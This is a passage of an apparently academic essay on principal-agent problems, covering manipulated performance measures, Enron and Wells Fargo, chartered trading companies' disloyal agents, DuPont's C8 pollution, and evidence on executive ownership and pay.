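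Electronics companies' choices also fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research that found these companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure or where other work, such as promoting new products, mattered more. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a company changed one manager's pay. For example, people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply for a salaried job.

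### Faking the measure

Some managers raise the measure without doing the work it is supposed to represent. Suppose luck plays no part, and Daniel can increase recorded output either by working or by faking sales, each of which costs him half the square of the amount. If Ruth pays him a share b of recorded output, he supplies b of real work and b of fake work. The total gain is then b − b²/2 − b²/2, or b − b², which is largest at b = 0.5. Without faking, the best share would have been 1. Ruth has to halve it, even though Daniel bears no risk, because above 0.5 the cost of the extra faking exceeds the net gain from the extra real work.

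Holmstrom uses this model to explain the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank gave its branch managers strong rewards for selling more products to existing customers, and measured their performance daily. As it raised the sales targets, some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. Holmstrom thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more than the fines.

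Neglecting an unmeasured task can also harm people outside the company. Holmstrom thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive probably contributed to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is much easier to count than safety compliance is to monitor, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk. The spill had several suspected causes, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than the Wells Fargo case, in which staff faked the results that earned them bonuses.

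### Serving the share price

Even the share price can be a flawed measure of a chief executive's work, because managers can raise or maintain it at the expense of the company's underlying value. It may look like a better measure than others because investors try to estimate the company's whole future, including the effects of its reputation. Jensen had earlier looked to the stock market to discipline managers, but in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) he argued that the market can itself cause waste when it greatly overvalues a company.

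If a company's shares cost far more than the business is worth, its managers can't produce the results investors expect, except by luck. If they admit this, the price falls, their own shares lose value, and the board may look for someone more optimistic. So they have a reason to make the company look as if it is still growing. At first they may use the inflated shares to buy other companies, or raise money cheaply for ventures that will never make a profit. When that no longer satisfies investors, they may manipulate the accounts.

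Jensen's main example is the energy company Enron. At its peak, the stock market valued it at about $70 billion, but Jensen guesses it was really worth about $30 billion. Its managers tried to defend the other $40 billion, which would have vanished anyway, and in doing so destroyed the sound part of the business too. A manager who owned 1% of a company in that position would have held shares worth $700 million at the market price and $300 million at their true value. If she could sell before the truth came out, she could gain up to $400 million by delaying it, even if the delay ruined the company, and the more shares she owned, the more she could gain, in direct proportion.

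Managers at the telecommunications company Nortel bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion between 1997 and 2001, paying largely with Nortel shares. They later wrote off most of these purchases and closed many of the businesses. By the end of 2001, Nortel's share price was 44% lower than when the chief executive took over in 1997. Even shareholders who had bought before the boom therefore lost money, although a company can in principle make its original shareholders richer by using overpriced shares to buy real assets cheaply.

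Smaller sacrifices for the sake of appearances seem to be common. Jensen cites a survey in which researchers asked 401 finance chiefs what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they might cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than 55% said they might delay a new project, even at a small cost in value. The answers were hypothetical, but managers had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money.

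Jensen also cites a comparison of 100 companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 and 2001 with 100 similar companies that did not. Chief executives in the first group held an average of $30.1 million in share options that they could have exercised at a profit, compared with $2.3 million in the second. The options may have tempted them to mislead investors. But an inflated share price makes options more valuable, so the gap could exist even if the options had no effect on behaviour. Jensen wanted data on all companies, including those that never corrected their earnings, to determine which caused which.

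Takeovers can't solve this problem, because nobody can expect to profit by buying an overvalued company and revealing what it is worth. *CEO Pay . . . and how to fix it* (Jensen, Murphy and Wruck, 2005) proposes still paying managers partly in shares, but stopping them from selling too soon. It also proposes that boards consult short sellers, investors who have bet that the price will fall. A long holding period helps only if the company's true value becomes known before the period ends. Jensen admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

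### When loyalty to owners is the problem

Suppose the owners could overcome all these difficulties and find a manager who did exactly what was best for them. She might still do a great deal of damage. Consider a company with equity of $10 million, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by that amount. The manager can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $40 million. Limited liability means that the owners can lose only their $10 million, so the other $30 million falls on someone else. In millions of dollars, the results are:

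| | If it succeeds | If it fails | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +20 | −10 | +5 |
| Others | 0 | −30 | −15 |
| Everyone together | +20 | −40 | −10 |

Owners who care only about their average return want the gamble, and a perfectly loyal manager takes it. This requires no fraud or laziness, and better monitoring by the owners would only make it harder for a more cautious manager to refuse.

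A manager whose interests differ from the owners' may be safer for the public. Suppose she owns 1% of the shares and has a job worth $2 million to her, which she would lose if the gamble failed. Her shares would gain $50,000 on average, but the risk to her job costs her $1 million, so she turns the gamble down. The owners think she is timid and is costing them an average of $5 million. If they raise her stake above 20%, her average gain from the shares exceeds $1 million and she accepts. The larger stake aligns her interests with the owners', but the gamble leaves everyone together $10 million worse off on average. For this reason, the shareholdings of bank chiefs before the 2008 crisis could have either restrained them or encouraged them to gamble.

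It also matters who bears the other $30 million. If lenders do, they may see the danger in advance and charge more interest, or lend only if the company agrees to avoid such gambles. Jensen and Meckling count the costs of this conflict between owners and lenders as an agency cost of debt. Owners who pay that cost when they borrow have some reason to accept limits. People who live near a factory usually have no such contract with its owners, and can't charge them more for taking risks.

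Owners become more careful when they have more to lose. With equity of $20 million, they would gain or lose the same amount and have no reason to prefer the gamble. With $40 million, they would bear the whole loss and lose $10 million on average, the same as the combined average loss for everyone affected. The danger is therefore greatest in a company that can cause far more harm than it can pay for, as a frontier AI company might.

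## Historical cases: trading companies and a chemical plant

Smith drew most of his evidence from trading companies whose employees worked months of travel away from their directors. Historians who have studied the companies' records disagree about how much control the directors had, and even about whether the employees' disobedience hurt business. The case of DuPont, an American chemical company, is the reverse of Smith's problem, because its managers may have done what was best for shareholders when they let a toxic chemical into the drinking water around one of their plants.

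### Private trade in the East India Company

In 1600 the English East India Company received a royal charter that gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its directors in London sent ships to trading posts, where resident merchants called factors bought goods through local brokers and stored them for the voyage home. The posts were often 6,000 miles away, or six to eight months by sea, so years could pass before the directors punished anyone. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) explains that the directors also got most of their information about Asian markets from employees, the same people they wanted to check. Ships' officers carried the factors' reports home, and they lived together for long periods and could easily agree on a story.

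Factors and captains both traded on their own account. Some factors competed with the company, "borrowed" its money for private ventures, and claimed its tax privileges for their own goods. Captains had the right to carry a limited amount of private cargo, and often smuggled more into England. Erikson and Bearman think these practices slightly reduced profits without changing the company's trade much. The captains' part in the "country trade", which carried goods from one Asian port to another, had larger effects. The company had abandoned this trade by 1680, but captains continued it in ships the company was paying for.

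The directors could see that a ship was late, but a captain could always blame the weather. Silverman and Ingram's *Managing Agency Problems in Early Shareholder Capitalism* describes the same difficulty for owners of transatlantic ships, who could rarely tell whether the captain or bad luck was to blame when a ship sank, fell to privateers or arrived too late to sell its cargo well. The paper studies ships between 1744 and 1785 whose captains owned part of the vessel. An East India captain also had a large stake in his voyage, but it was in his own cargo.

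The company tried making employees swear not to trade in its goods and demanded a bond, which they would forfeit if they broke the oath. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, complained that he had to put up £500 or £1,000. On how well people had kept the oath, he wrote, "let their own consciences be the judge". He later became a private trader himself. A bond might fail if the chance of being caught was small. If a captain thought that chance was one in twenty, a £500 bond would cost him £25 on average, so he would come out ahead on any private deal that made more than £25 in profit.

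Short of money, the company then gave up watching its employees closely and tried to appease them. It let officers and seamen fill a sizeable part of the hold with their own goods when they sailed between Asian ports. This helped it recruit men for badly paid work in which 15% to 20% died each season, but it also gave captains a reason to stay longer in Asia. The company leased its ships and had to pay their owners a fee for every delay. These fees may have taken as much as 36% of a season's profits. The company offered captains a bonus for punctuality, but until the 1780s the shipowners could sell a captaincy or leave it to an heir, so the company had little say over who commanded its ships.

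### Whether disobedience helped the company

Captains didn't record their private trade in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from ships' routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They left out simple trips back and forth between two ports, because the company sometimes hired its ships out for local freight. Of the 1,070 voyages from 1680 to 1764 that they classified, 288 met both conditions.

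The same signs could also come from a captain who was lost or slow. Erikson and Bearman checked how many of the regions on his route each captain already knew, since private trade required local knowledge. Captains who knew four or more regions made 41 voyages, of which 27 (66%) looked like private trade. Captains who knew only one made 367, of which 66 (18%) did. But the share was higher among captains who knew none, at 79 of 303 voyages (26%). Some of these novices were probably just bad at their job, so the measure counts a little incompetence as disloyalty.

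Erikson and Bearman then mapped the company's trade, linking any two ports that a ship had sailed between, and removed the suspected private voyages. In the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728, the remaining ports split into two unconnected groups. Removing the same number of other voyages, bound for the same destinations, did less damage. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that the company later used. Erikson and Bearman argue that these links spread news about prices and gave the company other sources of supply when one failed, which helped it dominate the region's trade by the mid-eighteenth century.

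The comparison exaggerates the traders' contribution. Erikson and Bearman chose these voyages partly because the ships wandered from port to port, and a ship that wanders will link more ports whatever its captain's motives. The matched voyages had the same destination but not the same number of stops. The map also measures connections rather than profit, so we can't use it to judge whether the new markets were worth more to shareholders than the late fees they paid for them.

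The directors of the Dutch East India Company refused to let employees share in the country trade and tried to control them from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Officials there protected the income they already had, siphoned off profits, and failed to open direct trade with China. Erikson and Bearman think this rigidity helped the English overtake the Dutch. Two companies are too few to be sure, but the Dutch case shows that tighter control can shift the problem from captains to their supervisors.

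Nobody in London seems to have planned any of this. The directors' letters are full of demands for "quick despatch", and the directors clamped down on the captains once they could. After its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the company began to acquire territory in India. It then had the means to control its captains, and its ships visited fewer ports, so the captains' private trade was largely over by the time Smith published. His complaint about fraud and waste concerned employees who were extracting land taxes from the Indian countryside, so the captains' usefulness as explorers doesn't answer it.

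Erikson and Bearman write that private trade brought "benefits for all participants", but in one of their own examples, a captain's private trade harmed the company's owners a little and people outside the company far more. Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, left England for Bengal in November 1752. He spent from April to July at Madagascar, where he bought 74 enslaved people for goods including guns and brandy and took another 71 from a second ship. The company had no official part in the slave trade at the time. Kent put down a revolt, sailed on to India, traded between several ports, and missed his season, so the company lost an extra year.

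### Control at the Hudson's Bay Company

Historians had long agreed that the chartered companies' own agents were their "worst enemies", but few had looked in the archives for proof, according to a grant summary from the National Science Foundation, an American research funder. The economic historians Carlos and Nicholas did look, and they came to a more favorable view of the Hudson's Bay Company, the fur trader that Smith thought could be nearly as vigilant as a partnership. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990) argues that the company understood the problem and developed ways to reduce it, including employment contracts, systems of control, and a social structure at its posts that suited its aims.

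The theory in the previous sections suggests how such methods could support each other. Suppose a trader at a post earns £10 a year more than he could elsewhere and expects to stay five more years. Dismissal would then cost him £50. If the chance of being caught with private furs is one in five, the risk of dismissal costs him £10 on average. Careful records of the furs bought and the goods handed over might raise the chance of detection to three in five, and the average cost to £30, without any increase in wages. A bond adds to what he would lose if caught, and an oath may make him ashamed in front of colleagues who have kept theirs. With only a few months left on his contract, he has much less to lose. Erikson and Bearman, citing a 1992 article by Carlos, write that oaths and bonds failed with employees on short contracts at the Hudson's Bay Company too.

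The company also seems to have tolerated some private dealing. *Covenant Servants*, an article on its employment contracts between 1670 and 1782, describes men at the bay who trapped or traded for themselves and split the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship. When the company took a share, it gained income and some knowledge of what its men were doing, whereas a deal with the captain just meant that he had something to hide too.

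In *Managing the Manager* (1993), Carlos and Nicholas tried to measure how serious opportunism was among the Hudson's Bay Company's managers. They built a mathematical model of the company's relations with its managers, fitted it to company records, and simulated the results. They concluded that opportunism was a real danger but that the company had its managers under control. The economic historians S. R. H. Jones and Simon Ville disagreed. According to Erikson and Bearman, Jones and Ville wrote in 1996 that histories of the company and its rivals contain abundant evidence of persistent opportunism, which the companies fought for years with little success.

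The two sides could both be partly right. The company may have kept trying to stop private trade because some of it always continued, and still lost only a modest amount. The records don't show how much it lost, because a trader who hid furs would also have kept them out of his accounts, and a model fitted to those accounts may make him look more honest than he was. If the company did control its managers better than the East India Company controlled its captains, its contracts may not be the reason, since it also had fewer shareholders and almost no English rivals trading into the bay.

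### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents that came out in later lawsuits to work out what the company's executives knew and what they stood to gain.

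By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that it builds up in the body and does not break down. In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled C8 while pregnant. Two had defects of the eyes and nostrils, and the company moved its female workers out of the unit without telling the authorities. Early in 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found C8 in it.

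That May, the heads of DuPont's nine business units met to choose between stopping the use of C8, continuing with measures to limit the pollution, and continuing without them. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted the company to stop. They chose to continue without the measures, and production more than doubled.

The documents don't prove that anyone decided to poison the neighbours. The memo of the meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though its author left out important findings. But the executives paid more attention to the workers' exposure than to the neighbours'. DuPont had set strict exposure limits for its own workers, and the executives were told that the plant was meeting them. The memo contains no safe limit for people who drank the water and no assurance about their exposure. Executives who were simply careless would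 probably have neglected both groups.

### Why the pollution paid

Shapira and Zingales compared the cost of limiting the pollution with the penalty DuPont could expect if it did not. DuPont began paying large penalties only in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. A penalty due in 33 years costs a company much less than the same penalty today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales estimated that paying a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was equivalent to paying $100 million in 1984, which implies a return of about 7.2% a year.

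If A is the cost of limiting the pollution, S the penalty in 1984 money, and p the chance of having to pay it, a company that cares only about money limits the pollution when

p × S > A

Shapira and Zingales calculate that polluting paid as long as the executives put p, the chance of punishment, below 19%. With S at $100 million, this implies that limiting the pollution would have cost roughly $19 million. A shorter delay would have lowered the threshold sharply. If the same $1 billion had fallen due after ten years, it would have been worth about $500 million in 1984, and polluting would have paid only if p was below 4%.

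Nobody knows how likely the executives thought DuPont was to be caught. Insiders called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", so they evidently feared a large penalty, but they may still have thought it unlikely. DuPont was caught through a series of chance events. A farming family near the plant lost its cattle, and local regulators blamed the family's care of the animals. The family found a lawyer and sued, and the lawsuit forced DuPont to hand over its files. Even then, victims had to wait for a panel of independent scientists, which in 2012 linked C8 to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Shapira and Zingales find it hard to believe that anyone in 1984 would have put the probability of all this above 19%.

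If they are right, the executives served the shareholders well. But if the executives had thought the chance was 40%, polluting would have cost shareholders $40 million on average to save $19 million. The executives might have chosen it anyway, because they could expect to leave before the company had to pay. The decision would then have been disloyal to the shareholders as well as disastrous for the neighbours. The documents cannot rule this out because nobody wrote down the odds, so the claim that loyalty caused the harm depends on a judgement about what the executives believed them to be.

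About 70,000 people drank the contaminated water, and by 2012 doctors had diagnosed 3,500 of them with one of the six conditions. C8 may not have caused every case, since one of the conditions, high cholesterol, is common anyway. DuPont settled the patients' claims for $670.7 million in 2017, or about $190,000 each. In each of the few cases that had gone to trial, courts had ordered the company to pay between $1.6 million and $12.5 million.

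### Why nothing deterred it

Lawsuits failed to deter DuPont mainly because they came so late. Regulators could have acted sooner, but the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, exempted chemicals already in use from the checks on new ones. The act also relied on companies to report the dangers of their own products, which gave DuPont a reason not to look for more dangers. When damaging information reached regulators, DuPont could soften their response, partly by hiring former officials.

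A bad reputation might have hurt the executives even if the courts did not. Shapira and Zingales searched the press coverage for those who ran the business in the 1980s and found that they had died or retired by the time the news broke, or were not mentioned. The career concerns that Holmstrom modelled therefore gave them little reason for restraint. DuPont itself was admired as an environmental leader for most of this period and had the means to cast doubt on damaging research. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters immediate, certain harm to a few victims but does little to deter slow, uncertain harm spread across many people.

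Courts, regulators and journalists usually have different weaknesses, so one can catch what another misses. Here they all needed information that only DuPont had. Larger fines would not have solved that problem, and might have given the company more reason to hide the evidence. Shapira and Zingales propose instead to reward employees who expose pollution by letting them sue on the government's behalf. They would also have courts add interest to damages at the market rate from the day of the harm, so that a polluter would gain nothing by delaying payment.

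In a 2022 survey, leading financial economists were asked whether maximizing profit causes significant harm to outsiders, and 47% said no, while 30% said yes. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed like the kind of company least likely to cause such harm, since it could afford to control its pollution and was proud of its reputation. If all the safeguards could fail there, they are not reliable everywhere, but one case cannot show how often they fail. We know about the 1984 meeting only because a lawsuit uncovered it. A company that paid to clean up would have given nobody a reason to sue, and one that was never caught would still have its files private, so well-documented scandals could make decisions like DuPont's look more common or rarer than they are. Since Shapira and Zingales circulated early drafts, other researchers have begun to test parts of their account on larger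 numbers of companies, including whether big firms influence the local news and whether they escape blame by spinning off the units that pollute.

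## Statistical comparisons: managers' stakes and company results

Economists can't tell from a single company such as DuPont how managers' stakes affect companies in general, so since the 1980s they have compared hundreds or thousands at a time. They broadly agree on how large the stakes are but disagree about whether larger stakes improve results, mainly because companies and their managers choose the stakes themselves.

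### How large the stakes are

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Their data covered large listed American companies from 1974 to 1986. Murphy later recalled that they wanted a figure comparable to the manager's shareholding in Jensen and Meckling's model, but one that counted every way the company's results affect her wealth. This effective ownership share includes her shares, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), bonuses, salary changes and risk of dismissal.

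Most of the $3.25 came from shares the chief executives already held. The threat of dismissal contributed only about 30 cents, even assuming that a dismissed chief executive received no severance pay and found no other job before retirement. *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), reports that the yearly chance of being forced out is only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the worst-performing tenth of companies than in the best. For a chief executive who values the job at $20 million, that difference is an expected loss of $400,000 to $1.2 million. This may understate the threat, because some chief executives who leave "voluntarily" after bad results would have stayed if results had been better.

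Jensen and Murphy thought the stakes were too small to motivate anyone, and blamed politicians, unions and the press for making boards afraid to pay large rewards for success. Hall and Liebman replied in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* (1997) that a small percentage of a huge company is still a lot of money. In their data on large American companies from 1980 to 1994, the typical chief executive became $1.8 million richer if the company's share performance rose from the median to the 70th percentile. In 1994 a 10% rise in a company's value went with a rise of about 39% in the chief executive's pay for the year, counting gains on shares and options already held, compared with 12% in 1980. Hall and Liebman did not claim that these incentives were strong enough.

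The two sides were measuring different things, and both measures are still in use. To calculate the percentage, researchers usually count shares and options and leave out the smaller effects of salary and dismissal. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its chief executive holds 200,000 of them plus 300,000 options that each gain 50 cents when the share price rises by a dollar. The options count as 150,000 shares, so she effectively owns 0.35%. Edmans and his co-authors give these medians for American chief executives in 2014:

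| Companies | Effective share | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (S&P 500) | 0.34% | $67 million |
| Medium (S&P MidCap 400) | 0.61% | $24 million |
| Small (S&P SmallCap 600) | 1.26% | $13 million |

The percentage of the company a manager owns matters more for perks, and the dollar value of that stake matters more for decisions that affect the whole company. A reorganisation that raises a large company's value by 1% earns its typical chief executive $670,000. Edmans and colleagues conclude that today's chief executives have good reason to reorganise their companies but may still waste money on perks, which boards would do better to control by supervising them directly.

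The percentage at large companies doubled from 0.37% in 1992 to 0.74% in 2002, as boards handed out options, and then fell. *Trading Away Incentives* (Colonnello, Curatola and Xia, 2022) reports that between 1992 and 2020 the average chief executive owned 0.33% of the company's shares on appointment and 1.22% after ten years. Few chief executives stay ten years, and those who do may not be typical.

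Executives' stakes would grow faster if they kept the shares they received. Stock awards make up 71.6% of the median pay package for S&P 500 chief executives (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *CEO Pay Study*, 2025), and the median package reached $17.7 million in 2025 (Batish, *S&P 500 CEO Compensation Growth Slows to Lowest Rate Since 2022*, 2026). But Colonnello and his co-authors found that when executives receive restricted shares, which they can't yet sell, they largely offset them by selling unrestricted shares. In the eighth year, these sales reduced the average chief executive's holding by about $14.4 million, more than ten times that year's salary and bonus.

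The way boards set share awards can also weaken the link between chief executives' wealth and company results. *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* (Ferrari, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examines companies that match their rivals' pay regardless of performance. Suppose a board awards its chief executive $12 million of shares every year. At $100 a share, she receives 120,000 shares. If the price halves, her next award is 240,000 shares, so she gains more from any recovery than she would have if the price had never fallen. The paper finds that such policies make chief executives' long-term wealth less sensitive to the share price, even though they receive more of their pay in shares.

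### Company value and entrenchment

In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988), Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny examined whether companies do better when their managers own more of them, using data on 371 of the largest American companies in 1980. They measured success by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. A high Q suggests that investors expect the managers to use those assets well. Q rose as the board's combined shareholding went from zero to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose again, more slowly, above 25%.

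They attributed the fall to entrenchment. A manager is entrenched when she holds or influences enough votes that nobody can remove her. As in the earlier model, a bigger shareholding makes her bear more of any loss, but it can also end her fear of dismissal. Suppose a project would cost the company $10 million and give her a private benefit worth $2.2 million. She values her job at $2 million and would certainly lose it over the project unless she had enough votes to protect herself.

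| Her shareholding | Loss on her shares | Loss of her job | Total cost to her | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 million | $2 million | $2.1 million | Takes the project |
| 4% | $0.4 million | $2 million | $2.4 million | Refuses |
| 20% | $2 million | none | $2 million | Takes the project |
| 40% | $4 million | none | $4 million | Refuses |

With 20% of the shares, the manager is safe from dismissal but still bears too little of the loss to restrain herself. With different numbers, if she placed little value on her job or if 20% were not enough to protect it, her conduct would simply improve as her shareholding grew.

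If entrenchment is the reason for the fall, company performance should worsen as chief executives hold more votes, but improve as they have more money at risk. Papadopoulos examines votes and money separately in *CEO Ownership, Corporate Governance, and Company Performance*. Chief executives with many votes were six to ten times more likely than others to run companies where some shares carry extra votes. They were also more likely to chair their own boards. Their companies had higher profit margins over three years but lower ones over five, so the comparison showed no clear benefit or harm from voting power. Companies performed better when their chief executives had more dollars invested in them, but Papadopoulos acknowledges that this may be because success raises the value of a manager's shares.

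The curve also has little bearing on most large companies today. Only 4% of S&P 500 chief executives have at least 5% of the votes, so the typical one is far below the level at which Q began to fall. Many of those with larger stakes are founders and heirs, who differ from hired managers in more than their shareholdings.

### Why stakes and results can move together

Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn had already given a reason to distrust such comparisons in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985). They studied 511 large American companies and found no significant relation between profit and the share held by a company's biggest shareholders. They argued that ownership could still matter, because owners choose how much to hold according to what suits each business, so a company with scattered owners may be one that needs little supervision. Ownership was more concentrated in companies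 with unstable results, where it is harder to tell bad management from bad luck, and less concentrated in regulated industries, where the regulator does some of the supervising.

If every company has chosen the manager's stake that suits it, comparing companies doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed its stake. In the earlier example of Ruth's shops, the manager's best share of the profit was 50% in the steady trade and 20% in the erratic one. Compared with a flat salary and no effort, these contracts make Ruth and the manager together $2,500 better off in the steady shop and $1,000 in the erratic one. Raising the manager's share in the erratic shop to 50% would turn the $1,000 gain into a loss of $1,250, but a researcher who saw only the shares and the gains might recommend it.

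Reverse causation is a separate problem, because a company's results can affect the size of a manager's stake. If the share price doubles, a $10 million holding becomes a $20 million one without any change in the manager's behaviour. The manager's percentage stake can rise too, because the value of options responds more strongly to the share price once it has gone up. A manager who knows that good results are coming may also hold on to shares she would otherwise have sold. Edmans and his co-authors found that both the percentage and the dollar value of chief executives' stakes were higher after several years of good returns.

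In *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership and the Link Between Ownership and Performance* (1999), Charles Himmelberg, Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia tried to account for lasting differences between companies. A software firm may be worth more relative to its assets than a pipeline operator, and its managers may also own more of it because outsiders find programmers' work harder to judge. Comparing the two would make it look as if managers' ownership had raised the software firm's value. They instead compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything about it that stays the same, and also adjusted for measurable features such as size. They could then no longer find a reliable effect of managers' ownership on performance.

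This undermines the earlier curve, but it doesn't prove that stakes have no effect. The economist Xianming Zhou objected in 2001 that managers' stakes usually change too little from one year to the next to affect incentives much, so a method that relies on those changes can miss a real effect. A manager whose stake rises from 0.33% to 0.35%, for example, has little reason to act differently. Colonnello and colleagues reply that even small changes can be worth a lot of money in large companies. The method also doesn't remove reverse causation, since a manager can still buy shares in the years when she expects the company to do well.

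*Performance for pay?* (Cooper, Gulen and Rau, 2010) reviews several studies that compare managers' pay with later company results. One of them, by John Abowd, covered 16,000 managers at about 250 large corporations from 1981 to 1986. Companies where pay responded more strongly to results were more likely to perform better than the median afterwards. Cooper, Gulen and Rau found, however, that very high pay was followed by worse results. They compared each chief executive's pay with that of others who ran companies of similar size in the same industry. Over the next three years, shareholders of companies in the top tenth for pay earned about 9% less than the expected return on similar shares. The average loss in the first year was $920 million, compared with average chief executive pay of about $23 million.

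The losses were largest where chief executives had kept options they could have cashed in at a profit, which the paper treats as a sign of overconfidence. They were also larger where the company had recently done very well. A big award may therefore be a sign that investors and directors are too excited about a company, rather than a cause of the losses that follow. High pay also differs from a large stake, although the paper reports a similar result for the total value of chief executives' shares and options.

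Edmans and colleagues warn that almost no events vary pay contracts as if by chance, and that some studies claiming to have found one rely on "bogus" substitutes. Economists have therefore also used outside changes, such as laws that protect companies from hostile takeovers.

### Risk and the size of the stake

We can check whether companies set managers' stakes as the theory predicts, even if we can't tell whether larger stakes improve results. In the linear contract, the best stake is smaller when luck has more influence on results. Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick tested this on about 1,500 of the largest listed American companies between 1993 and 1996. They ranked the companies by how widely their shareholders' returns varied in dollars. For each $1,000 gained by shareholders, the typical chief executive gained $27.60 at the least variable company, $14.52 at the company in the middle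 of the ranking, and $1.45 at the most variable.

These results also cast doubt on Jensen and Murphy's low figure. When Aggarwal and Samwick ignored risk, their estimate fell from $14.52 to $3.47. The companies with the biggest swings in value have the most influence on an estimate that lumps all companies together, and their chief executives have the smallest stakes.

Aggarwal and Samwick's second test compared executives within companies. A board can judge the head of a division by the division's profits, so it has less need to tie her pay to the whole company's results. *Performance Incentives Within Firms* (1999) found that for every $1,000 shareholders gained, heads of divisions typically gained $1.84, executives with responsibility for the whole company $3.14, and chief executives $12.77. The top five executives together gained $30.24, or about 3%. When Aggarwal and Samwick followed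 the same people from one job to another and allowed for the level of their pay, chief executives still gained $5.85 more per $1,000 than heads of divisions. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by people who become chief executives liking to own shares, but it could still arise because chief executives have more power to demand them.

Other researchers have not consistently confirmed the link with risk. Edmans and his co-authors list three studies that found smaller stakes in riskier companies, three that found larger ones, and seven that found no relation or a mixed one. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure risk. A $10 billion company that typically gains or loses 10% in a year has swings of $1 billion, while a $1 billion company that typically gains or loses 50% has swings of $500 million. The larger company is riskier in dollars but less risky in percentages.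 In the survey's own data for 1992 to 2014, chief executives' percentage stakes fell as dollar risk rose, even after allowing for company size, but increased with percentage risk.

Principal-agent theory can explain why managers would hold larger stakes in riskier companies, but also why they would hold smaller ones, so finding either pattern does little to support the theory. Risk makes a large stake more expensive, which favors smaller stakes. But as Demsetz and Lehn argued, risk also makes a manager harder to supervise, which favors larger ones.

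An owner who uses information well should compare a manager with her rivals, as Ruth compares Daniel with the shop across the street. Companies failed this clearer test, since Aggarwal and Samwick found little sign that executives earned less when the rest of their industry did well. Boards have since made such comparisons more often. In 2012, 48% of the companies that tied share awards to performance used at least one comparison with other companies. By 2025, 93% of the S&P 500 used performance share units, which are performance-based awards that pay out more shares if the company reaches its targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025).

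### Who decides what managers earn

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that managers largely choose their own pay, rather than having it chosen by the owners or a board acting for them. Directors want to keep their seats, often depend on the chief executive's goodwill, and lose little by overpaying her. A director who owns 0.01% of the company loses $500 when the board wastes $5 million on excessive pay. The advocacy group Public Citizen puts directors' pay at $47,373 a meeting, with an average of 7.1 meetings in 2024, so a seat is worth about $336,000 a year. In Bebchuk and Fried's view, public outrage is the main limit on pay, and managers prefer forms of pay that outsiders find hard to see or can mistake for a reward for good work.

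Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for such disguised pay in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). They isolated changes in company results caused by events outside the chief executive's control, such as movements in oil prices and exchange rates. Pay rose about as much for a dollar of lucky profit as for any other dollar, though luck should have had little effect if boards paid only for good management. The effect was weaker in companies with a large shareholder on the board, who has money at stake and the power to object.

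That last finding is the best evidence for capture, because other explanations of pay for luck apply whether or not a large shareholder is present. Holmstrom, for example, argues that oil executives' pay should vary with the oil price because they have to respond to it. Another explanation is that rival companies offer managers more in a boom, so a board has to raise pay to keep them. But a large shareholder who supervises a manager closely may also have less need to use pay as an incentive, which could weaken the link between pay and luck even if no board had been captured.

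Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier explained high pay without any failure by boards. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), companies compete for managers who differ slightly in talent, and the largest companies hire the most talented, because a small improvement is worth most to them. The paper estimates that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. In a company worth $500 billion, however, that comes to $80 million. In their model, pay is proportional to

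(size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of her own company)^(1/3)

A chief executive's pay only doubles if her company alone grows eightfold, but it rises eightfold if all companies grow that much, because rival companies can then afford to bid more for her. Between 1980 and 2003, the market value of large American companies rose about sixfold, and so did their chief executives' pay.

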